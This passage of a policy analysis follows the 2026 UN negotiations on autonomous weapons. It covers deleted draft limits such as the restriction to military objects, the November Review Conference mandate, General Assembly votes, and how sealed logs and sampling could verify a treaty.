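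It is unclear how this fits with a definition based on capability. Suppose an officer sends a drone to attack six chosen transformers, and the drone is capable of searching a whole city. It is an autonomous weapon by capability, but the officer's use of it may place it outside the definition. The chair said only that the two sentences should be read "together and consistently". The petrol-station strike in Zaporizhzhia could raise the same difficulty.

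### The ban on effects that users cannot anticipate

The set of elements follows the two-tier approach. In the December wording, its most important prohibition bars the use of autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". The ICRC called this paragraph essential in August 2026, and Türkiye, in its statement on the last day, still listed it among the paragraphs that use "must".

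For power stations, the result of the test depends largely on what counts as an effect. If only the blast counts, a drone that chooses among ten substations passes easily, because an engineer can predict the blast of a small warhead to within a few metres. If the loss of power at a hospital across town also counts, the user would have to know what all ten substations supply and would probably have to cap the number of strikes. The phrase "as required by IHL" refers to existing law, under which the ICRC counts foreseeable reverberating effects. The wider reading is therefore better, but the clause does not settle the matter for a state that disagrees.

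Under the December draft, states would have refrained from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully, except in small numbers for training and countermeasures. The chair deleted this paragraph on 3 September. He explained that some delegations could not accept "shall", which sounds like treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. The exchange is in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another machine-generated transcript. Austria and Brazil said they regretted the deletion but would not oppose the text over it.

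### What remained of human judgement and control

The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures that states should take to ensure it:

- operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations and due regard for ethics;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
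- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, for instance by learning in flight;
- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself;
- confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects".

According to Just Security, by the summer the text also stated that human judgement and control did "not imply constant direct human control", and context had become a list of factors for deciding how much judgement and control was appropriate. The limits on targets and numbers were the least controversial measures, since the Group had already agreed on similar non-binding ones. A measure on mission parameters was still in the text on the last day. Türkiye took it to allow anything a weapon does within parameters that a person authorised beforehand.

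The Washington Post's sources probably meant the human assessment of legal obligations when they described a person checking targets. If so, its deletion also ended the argument Sari had raised over whether a person had to make that assessment or only be accountable for it.

A smaller change, in word order, may also matter. The drafts referred to "human judgement and control", but both the chair and Türkiye's delegate, describing the text in September, spoke of "control and human judgement". If the adopted text has that order, "human" need not apply to "control", and a state could argue that software may supply the control as long as a person supplied the judgement. That argument could help it justify attacking a substation with a drone that had no radio link.

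### The lost limit to "military objects"

The restriction to "military objects" could have kept autonomous weapons away from most civilian infrastructure, but IHL does not define the term. If it meant any military objective, including a substation feeding a radar, the restriction would have added nothing, because attacks on other objects are already unlawful. The ICRC understood the term to mean only military objectives by nature, which would have ruled out city power stations, road bridges and apartment blocks. On either reading, the restriction was only a recommendation, because it was among the things states "should" do.

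The ICRC points out that a version of this limit was already in the May 2025 draft. It was still in the December draft but was gone from the draft final report that the chair circulated on 7 July 2026. The drafts do not record which delegations objected to it. In August the ICRC tried to restore it, this time explicitly naming military objectives by nature. By then there was little support for additions. On 3 September South Korea urged others to propose only "truly critical" changes, and Switzerland called the existing text a minimum. When the chair presented the adopted elements a week later, he mentioned no such limit.

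The safeguard that did not depend on the commander's view of a building's use is missing. A commander who believes that soldiers are using a power station or a block of flats can therefore send an autonomous weapon to look for it, subject to the general rules on attacks and whatever limits of time and area the commander considers appropriate.

### Testing, predictability and traceability

In July the draft required testing in realistic and variable conditions, and required the weapon's functions to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Traceability means that someone can reconstruct afterwards how the weapon selected its target, and explainability means that someone can give reasons for the choice. For a drone that recognises transformers, a realistic test would include snow, smoke, camouflage netting and similar-looking equipment, such as the cooling plant on a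 hospital roof.

Some delegations complained that these terms have no agreed meaning in IHL. On 3 September the chair kept the paragraph and added explanations. According to the Post, the requirement that weapons be predictable and reliable was gone within two days. The Post's account does not mention traceability. Afterwards the chair described a requirement that people *can* understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. An army could meet this standard by providing a thorough manual, even if nobody at the command post had read it. The December draft had been more demanding, because it said states should ensure that commanders and operators do understand the weapon.

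The deletion does less harm than it might, because the remaining ban on using weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated would cover a thoroughly unpredictable weapon. But that ban depends on the circumstances of each attack. A separate requirement would have given engineers a standard to meet before anyone used the weapon in war.

### Türkiye's conditions

Türkiye joined the consensus but stated conditions for the record. It denied that the references to control and judgement create a standard beyond existing IHL. It also said that every "must" reflects existing obligations and applies to each state only as far as that state already has them. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, so for Türkiye this reading excludes many of the obligations that bind the protocol's parties. It also rejected any duty to share source code or training data, and any use of the Group's work as a step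 towards a binding instrument.

Türkiye is right about the legal status of the text, and France and Portugal, which were much more favourable to it, also stressed that it was not a treaty. Just Security notes that the Group's agreed conclusions could still contribute to customary law in time, if states followed them and believed that the law required them to. A statement like Türkiye's makes that harder, because it is evidence that at least one state agreed to the text without accepting a legal duty to follow it.

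### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for a treaty had grown a great deal since 2021, when Human Rights Watch counted 40 countries calling for new law. By November 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 130 in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against (Edwards, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, 2026). Fewer states wanted a deadline. Campaigners asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol within one year (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for this mandate, and about a dozen states supported it. A clear majority backed a slower proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

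The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end. No other state supported the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Delegates continued in informal meetings without the observers, who included the European Union. On the last day, the delegation of Egypt, which has signed but not ratified the convention, shouted at the conference president in protest at the exclusion. The United States meanwhile proposed five more years of talks on non-binding guidelines.

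In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) traces how the wording weakened. Løvold supports a treaty, but the account is specific enough to be useful.

| Time | Mandate on the table |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
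| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" even after "legally binding" had been removed, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The parties adopted the final version of the text at about 4.30 a.m. on 21 November.

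Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary, diplomats quoted by the Guardian said that Russia obstructed in bad faith while the American delegates looked for a text that everyone could accept. These views are compatible, since the United States opposed binding rules from the start and got an outcome it could accept, but Russia was the state that refused the compromises.

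Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). Reports differ on France and Germany. NPR listed both among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, while the Guardian put them with the opponents. France proposed a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, which may explain the difference. China and Iran said they were open to a protocol. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that treaty supporters gave way in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

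The Group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, expected the talks to settle which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

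Since 2021, the parties have moved from elaborating "possible measures" to elaborating "an instrument", and they now have an agreed text to start from. Russia and the United States can still veto the instrument's content and legal form. Time alone may not bring the sides together. In *Lowest Common Denominator*, Geith (2026) analysed texts from these negotiations and found that persistent opposition from great powers, and the coalitions that weaker states form in response, hinder the gradual concessions expected under a consensus rule. The set of elements shows that concessions do happen, though in the final week they came mainly from those who wanted stricter rules.

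### The votes in New York

The same proposals do much better at the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass them. The Assembly has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, and in December 2024 only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. In 2025, 156 states voted in favour in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). The United States was by then among the few opponents. The 2025 resolution called on the CCW's parties to complete the set of elements "with a view to future negotiation". It also recognised that new technologies could help protect civilians in some circumstances.

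In October 2026 votes in favour in the committee rose to 163, and the ICRC describes the new resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. These resolutions are not binding, but they show that the consensus rule, rather than a lack of support, stops negotiations in Geneva.

### A treaty outside the convention

States have moved weapons negotiations outside the CCW before. In 1996 its parties tightened the rules on mines without banning anti-personnel mines, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and they signed a ban the following year. Norway led a similar process for cluster munitions, and states adopted a treaty banning them in 2008. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013 at a conference that required consensus, its supporters took the text to the General Assembly within a week, and the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to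 3.

A separate treaty could restore provisions dropped from the Geneva drafts, including a rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature. But it would probably not bind the countries whose strikes on infrastructure have caused most concern. The United States, Russia, China and Israel all stayed out of the treaties on mines and cluster munitions. Countries that joined could also end up planning operations with allies that had not, which Just Security warns could cause friction within NATO and split the law into competing versions.

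The possibility of taking the issue to another forum still gives treaty supporters some leverage. In September Russia told the preparatory meeting that discussing the issue elsewhere would be "counterproductive" and that the Group should remain a forum for it. Opinio Juris' *A Shared Interest, Divergent Agendas* (2026) had suggested before the September session that Russia, Israel and the United States might want a consensus text even though they oppose a treaty. One plausible reason is that agreement in Geneva keeps the subject in a forum where they have a veto. If so, a credible plan to negotiate elsewhere may win more concessions before 2028 than another round of drafting.

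### Could anyone verify a treaty?

Arms inspectors usually count or measure things such as missiles, warheads or drums of chemicals. Autonomy is not tied to a munition, a delivery system or a purpose, as Conn (2025) notes in a paper for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies. A drone that needs human approval to strike may differ from one that does not by only a single file, which a technician could install after the inspectors have left. Under the Group's definition, inspectors would have to establish what a drone is capable of, which is harder than watching what it does in a demonstration.

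A sealed log would help with part of this. The weapon's computer would record the software version, the target profile, the camera images and the operator's commands, each with a time. It would add a digital fingerprint to every entry, a short string of characters calculated from the previous entry, so a changed entry would no longer match the fingerprint in the next one. If the army lodged the latest fingerprint with an outside body every day, that body could tell if the army later rewrote the record. The fingerprint does not reveal the contents, so the army could keep its images and code secret until an inquiry had grounds to ask for them.

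Such a log could prove that an approval arrived four seconds after the picture of a transformer appeared on the operator's screen and that nobody had altered the entry since, but not that the operator knew a hospital relied on the same power supply. Nor could it prove that the record was complete and accurate, because an army might fit a second computer that records nothing, or program the first to log approvals that nobody gave. A one-way drone also usually destroys its log along with itself, and jamming may prevent it from transmitting a copy.

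Inspectors would not need to open every log. Suppose 5 per cent of an army's strikes broke the rules. If inspectors chose 20 logs at random, the chance that at least one would show a violation is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

With 60 logs, the chance is about 95 per cent. This assumes that the violation is visible in the log and that the inspectors choose which logs to check. The calculation is not valid if the army chooses them.

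Investigators can examine a strike without the attacker's help if they can reach the wreckage. At Zaporizhzhia, the evidence of autonomous target selection was in the software, where encryption might have hidden it. Even readable code shows only what a weapon could recognise. To establish what its commander knew about the petrol station, investigators need the attacker's files, and the Pentagon's handling of the Minab report shows how long a government can withhold them. The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body under Additional Protocol I, can investigate only with the consent of the states concerned, and Russia withdrew its general consent in 2019.

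The limit to military objectives by nature would have made such inquiries easier. If investigators found a target profile for city transformers in a weapon built to select its own targets, the profile would be strong evidence of a violation. It is much weaker evidence under a rule about judgement and control, because the army can reply that an officer had studied the substation that afternoon.

National legal reviews come earlier. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, and under the December draft they should also review changes that significantly affect how a weapon selects targets. Vestner's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* looks for methods in reviews of cyber weapons, which also have to assess software. A review that other states could read would prove that lawyers had examined a particular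 version for particular uses, and would show which tests they had relied on. It would not prove that a unit kept to those uses, because the unit could load a different target profile afterwards.

The December draft only encouraged states to exchange review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. A state could disclose a little more without revealing its code, by lodging a fingerprint of the software that its lawyers had reviewed. Investigators who recovered an intact module could then check whether the drone was running that version. But changing a single character of the code produces a different fingerprint, so an army that updates its drones every week would have to have its lawyers review each update and then lodge a new fingerprint.
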